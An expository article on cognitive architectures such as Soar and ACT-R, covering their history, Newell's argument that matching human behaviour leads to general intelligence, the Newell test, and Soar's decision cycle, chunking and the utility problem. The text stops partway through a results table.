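# Soar, ACT-R and other cognitive architectures as predicted routes to general intelligence

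## What is a cognitive architecture?

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that defines the permanent structure of a mind: its memory systems, the cycle by which it decides what to do next, and its ways of learning. The program's users supply the mind's knowledge, or the program acquires it by running. Researchers have built cognitive architectures since the 1970s, using ideas that go back to the 1950s, partly to explain how people think and partly to make machines that can think. Many of them expected a good enough architecture to lead to general intelligence, meaning the ability to do and learn most of the cognitive tasks that people can. ACT-R and Soar are the two oldest and most widely used architectures. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) puts the total at around three hundred and examines 84, of which 49 were still active.

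*Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) compares a cognitive architecture to the floors, rooms and doors of a building, and its knowledge to the tables, chairs and people that come and go. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, preferred a comparison with computers, in which the architecture is the hardware and the knowledge is the software (quoted in *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992). Soar's architecture is a program in C and C++, and people who build agents in Soar add knowledge by writing rules, without ever touching that code, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022). An agent that flies a simulated fighter plane and an agent that controls a robot run on the same architecture with different knowledge.

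The boundary between an architecture and what is built on it is often unclear. Rosie, a Soar agent that learns tasks from a human instructor, has a perceptual system for physical sensors that Soar itself lacks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos often could not tell from published accounts whether an ability came from the architecture or from custom work for one application, so they credited the architecture with everything its agents had shown. Langley leaves open whether architectures need to be changed to gain the abilities they lack or only need more knowledge. Defenders of any architecture can therefore blame its failures on missing knowledge, which makes a claim like "this structure is enough for general intelligence" rather hard to test.

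### Memories, rules and the decision cycle

Most architectures separate working memory from long-term memory. Working memory is a small, changing store of current perceptions, goals and unfinished reasoning. Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that both architectures represent each item in working memory as a short labelled link, such as *keys – location – unknown*. Long-term memory holds lasting knowledge, which researchers divide into procedural memory (skills), semantic memory (facts) and episodic memory (past experiences). Not every architecture has a separate store for each type. The earliest ones encoded everything, including facts, as rules, and Soar's builders added its semantic and episodic memories later.

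Procedural memory usually consists of production rules. A production rule has an if-part, which the architecture compares with working memory, and a then-part, which changes working memory or starts an action once the if-part matches. In Laird's robotics example, a rule marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than 8 inches away. Rules can contain variables, so one rule covers every object of a kind. Each rule fires when its own conditions hold, not when another rule calls it, so a programmer can add a rule without rewriting the rest.

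A model of someone who is leaving for work and can't find the car keys illustrates how these parts work together. Perception has put the hall, the front door and an empty hand into working memory, next to the goal of driving to work. The architecture compares its rules with those contents. One rule proposes getting the keys because the goal is to drive and there are no keys in the hand. Another proposes fetching a scarf because the weather is cold. The architecture selects one proposal, say the keys, and applies it, which records in working memory that the keys' location is unknown. That completes one cycle, and the changed contents start the next. Now a rule about missing objects matches and queries semantic memory, which returns the fact that the keys hang on the hook by the door. Perception then registers that the hook is empty. A rule for things that are not in their usual place queries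 episodic memory for the last time the keys were in view and retrieves last night's scene, with the keys on the kitchen table. The next cycles issue the motor commands for walking there. If the architecture includes learning, it stores something from the search, perhaps a new rule that goes straight to the kitchen table.

In models of human behaviour, selecting and applying one such step takes about 50 milliseconds. Laird makes the strong claim that in ACT-R and Soar, long chains of these small cycles produce all complex thought, with no extra module for planning or language. His demonstration, which James Boggs programmed in Soar, follows the same pattern as the search for the keys. The agent imagines the word "WOW", turns it upside down, recognises "MOM", looks up that person's sister in semantic memory, and searches episodic memory for when it last saw her.

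Architectures differ most in how they choose what to do next. When two proposed actions compete and nothing favours either, Soar reaches an impasse and treats the choice as a new problem to solve, while ACT-R chooses using numerical values it has learned from experience.

### From the Logic Theorist to production systems

In 1955 Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw set out to write a program that could reproduce the proofs in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Simon worked through the procedure by hand that December. On 9 August 1956 the finished program, the Logic Theorist, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, as Laird and Rosenbloom recount. It used heuristic search, applying operators that combined or altered known theorems and following rules of thumb to choose among the many operators at each point. Its builders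 avoided brute force because they wanted it to find proofs roughly as people do.

The Logic Theorist could do only logic, and recordings of people thinking aloud over logic problems showed that they used a more goal-directed strategy than the program did. The same three men began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 to address both shortcomings. Its main method was means-ends analysis, which finds the most important difference between the present situation and the goal, then picks an operator that reduces it. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a trip from Pittsburgh to Menlo Park, California. The difference is more than 2,000 miles, so the program selects a flight. The traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so the program treats these as a subproblem and applies the same method. Nothing in the method itself is specific to travel. Newell later called GPS the first program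 with pretensions to generality, because it kept the structure for solving problems separate from the description of any one task. This separation was an early form of the distinction between architecture and knowledge.

Newell and Simon could see faults in GPS from their own data. People solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a digit, were guided both by their distance from the goal and by knowledge that applied in particular situations, such as "if D is 5, then T is 0." Another fault was that GPS's subroutines pursued one approach in ever greater depth without taking the wider problem into account. The remedy was the production system, a program that stores knowledge as small if-then units and matches all of them against one shared working memory. Newell lectured on the idea in 1967 and published on it in 1972. The first cognitive architectures were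 production systems.

Production systems kept one of GPS's faults. A programmer had to tell GPS which operators and which features of a situation mattered, and someone had to write a production system's rules. By 1976 Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon had come to believe that nobody could build very large rule sets by hand, and that a system should acquire all its rules from instruction. None of the systems they then built could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size. Newell called the project "a first-class failure". Soar, which followed in 1982, came partly out of the project's frustrations, and its designers still had to work out where all the knowledge would come from.

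### Three aims behind similar programs

People have put this common machinery to quite different purposes, and it is easy to judge one project by the standards of another.

The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, and Langley describes its main purpose as explaining human data. The review article *ACT-R* likewise presents it as a set of mechanisms for predicting and explaining human behaviour. Its models are judged by psychological fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce what people do, including their timing, errors and learning curves. For example, a model of a child's arithmetic fails if it is faster and more accurate than the child.

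Soar's builders care more about capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do, whether or not it does them as people do. They based Soar's design on the human mind, but Laird names general AI agents as the primary goal and modelling human behaviour as a secondary one. ACT-R has the same two goals in the opposite order. This is a large difference in emphasis, but researchers have also run real-world agents on ACT-R and modelled human subjects in Soar.

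Ben Goertzel's OpenCog and Pei Wang's NARS are direct attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenCog combines several reasoning and learning methods. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) draw on cognitive science for its current version, Hyperon, without trying to copy the human mind in detail, and they regard human-level intelligence as a somewhat arbitrary waypoint. NARS relies on a single reasoning technique. In *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, Wang (2025) wants NARS to follow the same principles as the human mind, but at a very abstract level. He defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while having insufficient knowledge and resources.

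Of these projects, OpenCog is the one whose builders most plainly promised general intelligence. Goertzel and colleagues believe that Hyperon has the breadth and complexity to reach the human level and go beyond it. Wang aims to build a general-purpose "thinking machine", though this is more a goal than a prediction of success. Soar draws on psychology, but it was also meant to lead to general intelligence. *Soar: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1986) states that the ultimate goal of all such work is to provide the foundation for a system that can perform the full range of cognitive tasks. A further report, *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, lists capabilities that such a system would need.

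ACT-R is harder to classify as a route to general intelligence. Kotseruba and Tsotsos include it in the small group of architectures that explicitly pursue AGI, alongside Soar, NARS, LIDA, Sigma and CogPrime (the design behind OpenCog). They also see modelling the human mind as a step towards human-level AI, which may be why they included ACT-R. The descriptions by Langley and Laird count for more here because they concern the main purpose of the work on ACT-R. It is fair to fault ACT-R for a wrong prediction about reaction times, but not for failing to become a general intelligence. The same applies to EPIC, which models how long people take when they do several things at once, and even more to specialised designs such as MusiCog, which deals with music. Failure to reach general intelligence counts against Soar, OpenCog and NARS because their builders said it was their goal.

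### How a research programme can be a forecast

A project may amount to a prediction even if its builders never publish one. Laird and Rosenbloom wrote that in the summer of 1983 they and Newell decided to "place their intellectual bets with SOAR as an architecture for general intelligence". The evidence that would settle such a bet depends on what its makers claimed. Researchers in this field have made claims about how to reach general intelligence, when it will arrive, and the limits of rival routes.

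A route claim holds that a certain way of building systems will lead to general intelligence. Such claims are hard to refute while the work continues, because a believer can always answer that the system needs more knowledge, more programmers or more money. Success by another route does not refute the claim either, unless the claimant said that there was only one route.

A prediction that general intelligence will arrive by a certain date can be checked when that date comes, provided that the forecaster said what would count as arrival. That proviso matters because definitions differ so much. Goertzel long defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which depends on what a system can do. Under Wang's definition, a system with modest abilities could already be intelligent if it adapted well with what little it had. A forecaster can also get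 the date right and the route wrong, if general intelligence arrives on time through someone else's method.

A limit claim says that a rival approach will not reach general intelligence. Langley made one in 2017, claiming that without research on how the different aspects of intelligence interact, AI might produce "idiot savants" that beat people in narrow arenas, but no agents with human breadth. A single counterexample would refute such a claim, but the lack of one so far does little to prove it. Langley's condition covers more than work on cognitive architectures, so a critic with a counterexample would first have to show that no research on how the parts of intelligence fit together went into it.

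The more recent claims about the limits of rival approaches concern large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text and other data, to predict and produce sequences. Its knowledge is stored in numerical weights rather than in separate rules that a programmer could read or edit one at a time. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human-level AGI would defy "simplistic cognitive architectures (like current LLMs or anything centered on these)". In the same introduction, they claim that Hyperon is a route to AGI, but either claim could be false even if the other is true.

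The words "anything centered on these" make Goertzel's limit much broader, because language models now often work inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and a loop of action. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) lists assembling the model's context, running tools, scheduling, and recovering from failure among the scaffold's functions. An agent built this way has a store for what it is currently working on, lasting records and a repeating cycle, much like the model in the car-keys example. If such an agent reached general intelligence, Goertzel's claim would be false, but people who believe that a mind needs a fixed structure around its knowledge could reasonably ask for part of the credit.

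## Why was matching human behaviour expected to lead to general intelligence?

Although Soar's builders put capability first, they treated reaction times, errors and learning curves from psychology experiments as evidence about how to build their agents. Most of the reasoning behind this came from Allen Newell, who developed it in pieces between the early 1970s and his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). A unified theory of cognition was his term for one set of mechanisms that explains all of human thought. The argument comes down to five steps:

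1. The human mind is the one known example of general intelligence.
2. Its generality comes from a small fixed structure, which works on whatever knowledge the person has.
3. Experiments have found many regularities in human behaviour. Each is compatible with many possible structures, but all of them together are compatible with very few.
4. A program that reproduces all the regularities will therefore have nearly the same structure as the mind.
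5. Given enough knowledge, that program will be generally intelligent too.

Few people at the time would have disputed premise 1. *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) starts from the seemingly unlimited range of goals that one person can take on, while granting that everyone meets problems too hard to solve.

Premise 2 was more of a working assumption. Rosenbloom and colleagues wanted Soar to have a few mechanisms, nearly all of which take part in every intelligent act, and they considered adding one only when they could not get an ability from the existing ones. They also chose to work above the level of neurons, and Laird still calls it a key hypothesis of Soar that the regularities at that level are enough to capture what the mind does. Rosenbloom and colleagues did not expect everyone to share these assumptions. Connectionists, who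 model the mind with networks of simple neuron-like units, were already working closer to the brain.

### Twenty questions with nature

Premise 3 began as a complaint about psychology. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) praised the papers he had heard at a symposium but doubted that such papers would ever combine into a coherent account of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as chess players' memory for positions, and 24 either-or questions that their experiments were meant to answer, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. Researchers seemed to hope that each answer would bring them closer to the truth, as in the game of twenty questions, but they never settled the questions. For example, people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then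 all those from the other than to report them pair by pair. Psychologists were still publishing new explanations of this 18 years and some hundreds of papers after the first one.

Newell argued that human behaviour is programmable, meaning that the same person can do the same task by very different methods, depending on goals, background knowledge and small changes in the payoff. An experimenter who doesn't know which method was used can't interpret the result. To work out which methods are open to someone, a psychologist needs to know the person's goals, the structure of the task and the fixed structure of the mind. Psychologists had said least about one part of that fixed structure, which Newell called the control structure. It determines the order in which elementary operations happen. Similarly, someone who knows that a programming language can add and store numbers knows little about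 what its programs can do until they also know how it orders those operations.

Allen Newell suggested that psychologists replace their flow diagrams with complete models that perform the task, or that they study all the parts of one complex activity, such as chess, together. He also proposed writing a single program to do all the small laboratory tasks, taking in the instructions for each one as a human subject does. Another version of this idea was a program that could take a standard intelligence test.

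Newell compared the search for the mind's control structure to working out a computer's machine language from only the output of running programs. A programmer can make almost any control structure do almost any task, but different structures need different amounts of time and memory, so a large and diverse enough set of tasks should reveal which one the system uses.

Newell was advising psychologists. He remarked in the same paper that artificial intelligence, his other field, already seemed to be accumulating results. If he was right about psychology, a single program that did many tasks would help to identify the structure of the human mind, but it would not follow that a computer with that structure would be intelligent.

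### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon (1975) gave a reason to think so in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds expressions, which are structures made of symbols, and has processes for creating, modifying, reproducing and destroying them. The symbols are physical patterns. An expression *designates* an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. In the model of someone looking for the car keys, the symbol for the keys designates the real keys, because what the model does next depends on where they are. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process the system can carry out. Newell and Simon added completeness conditions, including that a symbol may designate any expression and that the system can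 hold a practically unlimited number of expressions. General-purpose computers come close to meeting the definition.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The necessity claim was that anything with general intelligence would turn out, when someone analysed it, to be a physical symbol system. The sufficiency claim was that people could organise any large enough symbol system further so that it showed general intelligence. General intelligent action meant action with the same scope as a human's, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They compared the hypothesis to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and stressed that it was an empirical claim that could be false.

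If every general intelligence is a symbol system, as the necessity claim holds, then the human mind is one too, and a programmer can in principle give a machine the same organisation. The sufficiency claim implies that some organisation of symbols will be intelligent, but not which one, and no failed program can refute it because a different organisation might have worked. The human mind was an obvious place to look for the right one. As a matter of method, Rosenbloom and colleagues drew no distinction between human and artificial intelligence, so that they could use evidence about either in designing Soar.

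Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, asked why one architecture wouldn't do as well as another, since computer scientists have found many universal machines and each can simulate all the others. They answered with a list of ten requirements for a mind, of which flexible behaviour is only the first. A mind must also pursue goals, use vast amounts of knowledge, learn continuously from experience, and do these things in real time. The real-time requirement matters most for choosing between designs. They acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether every architecture has to be symbolic, and they left the connectionist alternative to another chapter of the same book.

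### Time-scale bands and the real-time limit

Newell sorted mental events by how long they take. He placed a new level at roughly every factor of ten, and the four levels between about 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds make up what he called the cognitive band. Rosenbloom and colleagues matched them with levels in Soar:

| Time scale | What happens | Level in Soar |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 ms | The mind gets access to the knowledge that a symbol refers to | Memory |
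| about 100 ms | It makes an elementary choice | Decision |
| about 1 s | It strings a few simple operations together | Goal |
| about 10 s | It attains a goal | Goal |

These times are accurate only to an order of magnitude, so the 50-millisecond step in models of human behaviour belongs with the elementary choices. The neural band is below the cognitive band, and the rational band is above it. In the rational band, an observer can describe people fairly well by what they want and know.

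Bowdoin College's *Unified Theories of Cognition*, a course page on Newell's book, points out that neurons take milliseconds to fire yet people recognise objects very quickly, which rules out many of the algorithms a brain might use. By the figures in the table, access to one symbol takes about 10 milliseconds and an elementary choice about 100, so there is room for roughly ten accesses in a row before each choice. Going through thousands of memories one by one would be far too slow, so a mind must search them in parallel or have some other quick way to find the relevant one. Soar meets this limit by letting all the rules that match the situation fire at once. But the limit did not produce the design, since Rosenbloom and colleagues describe the levels as a theoretical structure that they imposed on an architecture they already had.

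The time limit also constrains people most on very short tasks, which matter least for general intelligence. A person with a tenth of a second to respond has little time for any clever method, so the mind's fixed structure largely determines the result. Ten seconds allows about a hundred elementary choices, and people can reach the same answer in many ways. According to the Bowdoin page, Newell himself held that the constraints on cognition weaken as the time span grows. A computer's circuits are also much faster than neurons, so an engineer can ignore the particular number. Machines still face a looser requirement, which is to respond before the situation has changed.

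### The power law of practice

The power law of practice is the best example of a regularity in human behaviour that helped to build a machine. People get faster at a task as they repeat it, but each repetition helps less than the one before. The law is T = aN⁻ᵇ, where T is the time taken on attempt N, a is the time taken on the first attempt and b is the rate of improvement. If the first attempt takes 8 seconds and b is 0.5, the fourth takes 4 seconds, the sixteenth takes 2 and the sixty-fourth takes 1, so each halving of the time takes four times as much practice as the one before.

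The power law of practice holds for almost any task, which is why Newell and colleagues thought it might reflect the architecture. Tasks differ in the knowledge and methods they require, so a pattern found in nearly all of them probably comes from something that stays the same. Newell and Paul Rosenbloom built a model of human practice around the law, and the Soar group later turned the model into chunking, a general learning mechanism for machines that stores the result of solving an impasse as a new rule.

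This is a success for the idea that human data can suggest how to build a more capable program. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because other mechanisms might produce the same curve. Newell had also warned in 1972 that averaged data can mislead. If several people each learn something in one sudden jump, at different moments, their average is a smooth curve that describes none of them. A power law in averaged results is therefore a poor guide to the mind's structure until someone has checked that individuals follow it too.

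### The Newell test

In 1980 and again in 1990, Newell published a list of thirteen demands that the mind's architecture must meet. In 2003 John Anderson, the developer of ACT-R, and his colleague Christian Lebiere condensed the two lists into twelve criteria, which they named the Newell test. They proposed a way to judge theories on each one, then graded ACT-R and classical connectionism. They used "classical connectionism" to mean neural networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections.

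| Criterion | How to judge it | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute almost anything, with human-like failures? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time operation | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does it behave usefully in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
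| Coping with the unexpected | Can its agents survive in changing environments? | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Could it take a test of language proficiency? | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Can it explain what conscious and unconscious processes are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it show the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
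| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities unfold? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to how the mind evolved? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts map onto brain processes? | Best | Worse |

The grades rank each theory's results against its own other results. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst", so the totals can't be used to compare the two theories. Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to include connectionism, and they then felt that they shouldn't grade their own theory against someone else's. Two prominent connectionists, James McClelland and David Plaut, discussed the work with them but declined any part in it that might look like taking a position.

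ACT-R received its "best" rating because each step in it takes a definite time, so every ACT-R model makes predictions about timing. Its work on language was fragmentary, and Anderson and Lebiere did not know whether the architecture could process language as fast as people do. No ACT-R model had worked with a store of knowledge close to human size. Yet both theories had done well by psychology's usual standard of agreement with data from particular experiments, so a theory could evidently match a good deal of human data and still be far from human breadth.

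Niels Taatgen (2004) objected in *Poppering the Newell Test* that the test rewards a theory for the areas it covers when it should penalise false predictions. Taatgen had himself used ACT-R to model how children learn the past tense, and he thought Newell's list could be the basis for a stricter test. His objection matters for premise 3, which depends on evidence eliminating the wrong structures, because a theory can keep covering more areas indefinitely without anyone ruling out its rivals.

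### Does a good fit identify the structure?

Cooper and Shallice (1995), in *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, examine Newell's case in detail and conclude that he had not dealt with the difficulties that beset the grand theories of the 1930s, when psychologists such as Clark Hull tried to derive behaviour in general from a few principles of learning. They also conclude that he had not solved the problem of irrelevant specification, which arises because a program won't run until its author has settled every detail, including many that the theory leaves open. For example, if a Soar model of the search for the car keys takes just as long as people do, the match might be due to Soar's decision cycle or to the way the modeller happened to describe the kitchen.

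This is an objection to premise 3, because if modellers can fill the gaps as they please, the regularities narrow down the choice of structures much less than Newell hoped. Cooper and Shallice called Soar an impressive body of research but found it ill specified as a psychological theory and thought it did badly under close empirical testing. They did not reject unified theories altogether, and thought rigorous testing and great care over method could meet the difficulties.

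Newell had proposed some of that care in 1972, when he praised Donald Dansereau's thesis on how people work out problems such as 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had at least half a dozen adjustable numbers, such as the time it takes to move an item between memories, and he estimated them from separate small studies instead of choosing the values that made the model fit. Making one program do many tasks should have a similar effect, because an arbitrary detail that helps with one task may hurt another. But each new task also needs new rules, and the modeller usually writes them, which weakens this reply.

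Five years after Cooper and Shallice, Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, criticised the common practice of supporting a theory by showing that it fits the data. Suppose people take 450 milliseconds over some task and a model also gives 450. The match means little if the modeller could have adjusted the model to give anything from 200 to 900, if the measurements are so variable that 300 would have fitted as well, or if the model allows every result that anyone could reasonably have expected. A reader who sees only the close fit can't tell whether any of these is true. The criticism applies to premise 4, since a very flexible program could reproduce every known regularity and still have a structure quite unlike the mind's. Seth Roberts later wrote, in Science 2.0's *Thorstein Veblen and Experimental Psychology*, that the practice was continuing.

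Anderson and Lebiere replied that ACT-R need not fit one experiment in isolation. Its timing assumptions carry over from one model to the next, and undergraduates in their classes had built models that predicted actual response times without estimating any numbers from the data. This is a good answer when the prediction follows from settings the modeller cannot change, but it is less convincing when the modeller wrote the rules already knowing the human results.

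Part of the trouble seems to be the argument itself. Newell valued the mind's structure because it supports almost any method, but the more methods a structure supports, the less we can learn about it from any single piece of behaviour. Newell and colleagues admitted that it is difficult to see what an architecture contributes to behaviour underneath the programs it runs, and extremely difficult to compare architectures. According to WordDisk's *Unified theory of cognition*, even Simon, who had put forward the symbol hypothesis with Newell, preferred single simulation programs and "middle-range" theories to a theory of everything the mind does.

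### Would the right structure be general?

Premise 5 received the least direct defence. Rosenbloom and colleagues planned to extend Soar as far as they could by reproducing one classic result after another, and they expected it to approach general intelligence as the results accumulated. This plan could test the premise, but it gave no independent reason to believe it beforehand.

An observation by Newell himself makes the premise harder to believe. If an architecture supported the pursuit of goals perfectly, an observer could predict what people do from their goals, their knowledge and the task, and would see no sign of the architecture. It becomes visible mainly where it falls short, in memory errors, slips of the tongue and failures of rationality, so the data that best identify the human architecture are largely records of its limits. ACT-R has limits of this kind too. It can't remember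 a long list of digits arriving at one per second unless it has first learned many memory tricks, and it can't do mental addition and multiplication together as fast as it does either alone. Anderson and Lebiere counted such limits as successes, which they are for a theory of people, but an engineer who wants capability has no obvious reason to copy them.

Some human limits may be side effects of something useful. Anderson argued that forgetting is adaptive because information tends to become less relevant over time, and ACT-R lets old memories fade for that reason. A machine with a very large memory might benefit from the same mechanism. But this has to be shown for each limit separately, and Anderson and Lebiere conceded that a system could conceivably meet all their functional criteria without corresponding to the human mind. If so, matching human behaviour may not be the only way to look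 for general intelligence.

Premise 5 also assumes that the program has enough knowledge. Newell and colleagues note that people bring a lot of knowledge to any task, from instructions, experience with similar situations, education and growing up in a society. A program with the human structure would start with almost none of this.

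## How does Soar work, and what could it do?

Soar's designers expected every agent to run out of knowledge at some point. They wanted the agent to then work out what to do from what it did know, and to store the answer for reuse. Soar does both as part of the cycle it uses to make all its decisions.

### The decision cycle

A Soar agent acts by applying one operator after another. An operator is a single step of thought or action, such as moving a block, adding two numbers or querying memory. In a traditional production system, each rule is a possible action, and the program picks one matching rule to fire. Rosenbloom and colleagues instead treat Soar's rules as a form of memory retrieval. All the matching rules fire together, each bringing knowledge into working memory, and a separate procedure then chooses among the operators. A programmer can therefore write separate rules for when a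 move is possible, when it is a good idea and how to make it.

Suppose an agent controls a robot arm, and blocks A, B and C are side by side on a table. The goal is to stack them with A on B and B on C. The cycle, as Laird describes it, starts with input from perception. Elaboration rules then add conclusions that follow from what is in working memory, for instance that a block with nothing on it is clear. Next, proposal rules suggest operators. This agent has one such rule, which proposes moving one block onto another if the goal requires it there and both blocks are clear. The rule matches twice, so it proposes moving A onto B and moving B onto C. Any evaluation rules that match then compare the proposals. What all these rules add lasts only while their conditions hold, so if someone puts a cup on B, both proposals disappear.

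Once no more rules match, a fixed decision procedure selects an operator using preferences, which are marks that rules attach to operators. Rules can mark an operator as acceptable, rejected, best, worst, better or worse than another, or indifferent, meaning that the choice doesn't matter. The procedure discards the rejected operators and any that a better one beats, then chooses from the rest. It contains no knowledge about blocks or any other task. When no preference ranks one remaining operator above another, Soar picks between them at random only if rules have marked them as indifferent, rather than assuming that they are equally good.

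The selected operator's application rules then fire. Their changes to working memory persist and may include a command to the arm. Soar sends any such commands and begins the next cycle.

### Impasses and substates

Sometimes the agent's rules are not enough to determine what to do next. They may propose no operator, propose several without settling which is best, or include none that can carry out the selected operator. In each of these cases, called impasses, Soar creates a substate, which is a new workspace inside working memory linked to the old one. The same decision cycle runs in the substate until it produces whatever was missing.

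Laird gives the example of a robot that has selected the operator "fetch" but has no rule that performs fetching directly. In the substate, other rules propose smaller operators, such as remembering the current location, finding the object, going to it and picking it up. Some of these lead to further impasses and substates, until the robot reaches movements it can make directly. Planning works the same way.

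An agent also stays responsive while working in a substate. If it is deciding which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, Soar immediately selects the remaining operator and deletes the substate.

### A tie, from start to finish

The agent with the three blocks has two proposed operators and no preference for either, so it reaches a tie impasse. In the version of Soar that Laird and colleagues described in 1986, default rules then propose evaluating each of the tied operators in turn. These rules also mark the order of evaluation as indifferent, because otherwise choosing which operator to evaluate first would produce another tie, and so on without end.

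The agent has no rule that rates either move, so it reaches a second impasse inside the first. In the new substate, it copies the positions of the blocks and simulates a move. Suppose it first tries moving A onto B. This covers B, so the agent can't move it onto C, no rule proposes anything further, and the attempt ends without reaching the goal. The agent then returns to the original positions and simulates moving B onto C. A and B are both still clear, so the proposal rule proposes moving A onto B, and that move makes the tower match the goal. A rule that recognises success marks moving B onto C as best. This preference settles the original tie, so Soar deletes both substates along with the copied blocks, and the real arm picks up B.

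Chunking happens as soon as the substate has produced its result. Soar traces backwards from the new preference through the rules that led to it, and collects the facts those rules tested that had already been in working memory before the impasse. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, with variables in place of the particular blocks:

*If the goal is to have x on y and y on z, and x, y and z are all clear, and moving y onto z is a proposed operator, then moving y onto z is best.*

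The new rule includes nothing from the failed attempt with A, because the result did not depend on it. It also leaves out the colours of the blocks and the other objects on the table, because no existing rule examined them. Earlier versions of chunking put everything the existing rules had examined into the conditions, including dead ends, which made the new rules too specific to be of much use.

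The next time the agent has to build a three-block tower from clear blocks, the new rule fires along with the others. No tie occurs, so the agent makes the right move immediately without looking ahead, even with blocks it has never seen.

Laird and colleagues tested this on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three board. On one problem, Soar examined 20 positions without learning. With chunking on, it examined 15, because rules it learned early in the attempt helped later in the same attempt. When it repeated the problem, it examined only 10. When it instead practiced first on a different eight-puzzle problem, it examined 16 positions on the original one, so some of the learning carried over.

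A chunk can be no better than the reasoning behind it. In the eight puzzle, Soar rated moves imperfectly, and the learned rules reproduced its mistakes. In these experiments, chunking sped up reasoning that Soar could already do. Chunking can also store other kinds of knowledge, but the agent has to get them from a source such as an instructor or experience while working in a substate.

### The universal weak method

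Weak methods are general search procedures that need very little knowledge of the task. Hill climbing, for example, always takes the step that most improves the current position, and depth-first search follows one line to its end before trying another. Programmers usually write each method as a separate procedure and choose which one to run. In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell (1983) proposed a single way of organising knowledge that would produce the search behaviour suited to what the system knew about the task.

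The tie between the two block moves shows how this can work. That agent could recognise success but could not rate the positions in between, so it followed each line of moves until it succeeded or got stuck, which is depth-first search. If a programmer adds a rule that rates positions, the agent compares the positions its moves lead to and takes the best, which is hill climbing. If it also knows that an opponent makes every other move, the result is minimax, the standard method for games such as chess. The programmer never tells the agent to use any of these methods. Laird and colleagues list about thirty that Soar had reproduced, and most differ from a related method by only a rule or two.

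The claim that these methods emerge without programming is only partly true. Soar came with 52 default rules, including instructions for comparing tied operators and for looking ahead. Without these or some equivalent, it could fall into an endless series of impasses. The designers had therefore programmed much of what the methods have in common, while the differences between them emerged without programming. Soar had also produced a few of the more ambitious methods, such as solving a problem by analogy, on only one task each.

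Even so, this was a substantial result for people who wanted one structure for every task. It also gave an agent a way to find answers, which chunking could then store. But weak methods are weak because they search with little guidance, and choosing flexibly among them does not shorten the search.

### The utility problem

Learning reduced the number of steps in Soar's search, as intended. But Soar has to compare every rule with working memory on every cycle, so a learned rule can take more time to match than it saves. This is called the utility problem.

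Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect of chunking on eight tasks. After chunking, Soar needed 5 to 14 times fewer rule actions on all of them. But total matching time did not fall on four of the tasks, and on one, a magic-square puzzle, it quadrupled. Each action in that puzzle took about 25 times longer, although Soar had learned only five rules.

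This happens because the matcher looks for every possible way of satisfying a rule's conditions, whereas an agent searching for a solution can use its knowledge to ignore unpromising paths. If a rule has D conditions and each can match B different items, the number of partial matches may reach B + B² + … + Bᴰ.

In one of their examples, an agent has to get from one point to another four steps away on a large grid. Each point has four neighbours, so the agent at first considers four options at each step, 16 in all. It then learns a rule for any two points four connections apart. To match this rule, Soar has to follow every path of that length, which produces 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches in a single step. Most of this work is wasted, because the 256 complete paths lead to only 25 different places.

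Tambe and colleagues solved this by restricting what programmers could express. In the original grid, a point had an attribute "connected" with four values. Under the restriction, an attribute can have only one value, so the programmer has to use four attributes: up, down, left and right. The learned rule now describes one route, such as up, right, up, right, and matching it takes four partial matches. In general, the work needed to match a rule now grows only in proportion to its number of conditions.

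The drawback is that such a rule applies to one route only. An agent needs 25 of them to cover everything the single general rule covered, although matching all 25 still takes only 100 partial matches. The effect on running time was large in the three tasks that chunking had made slower overall:

| Task | Several values allowed: seconds before and after learning | One value allowed: seconds before and after learning | Rules learned under each scheme |
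|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 28.7 → 34.6 | 26.7 → 8.9 | 11 and 86 |
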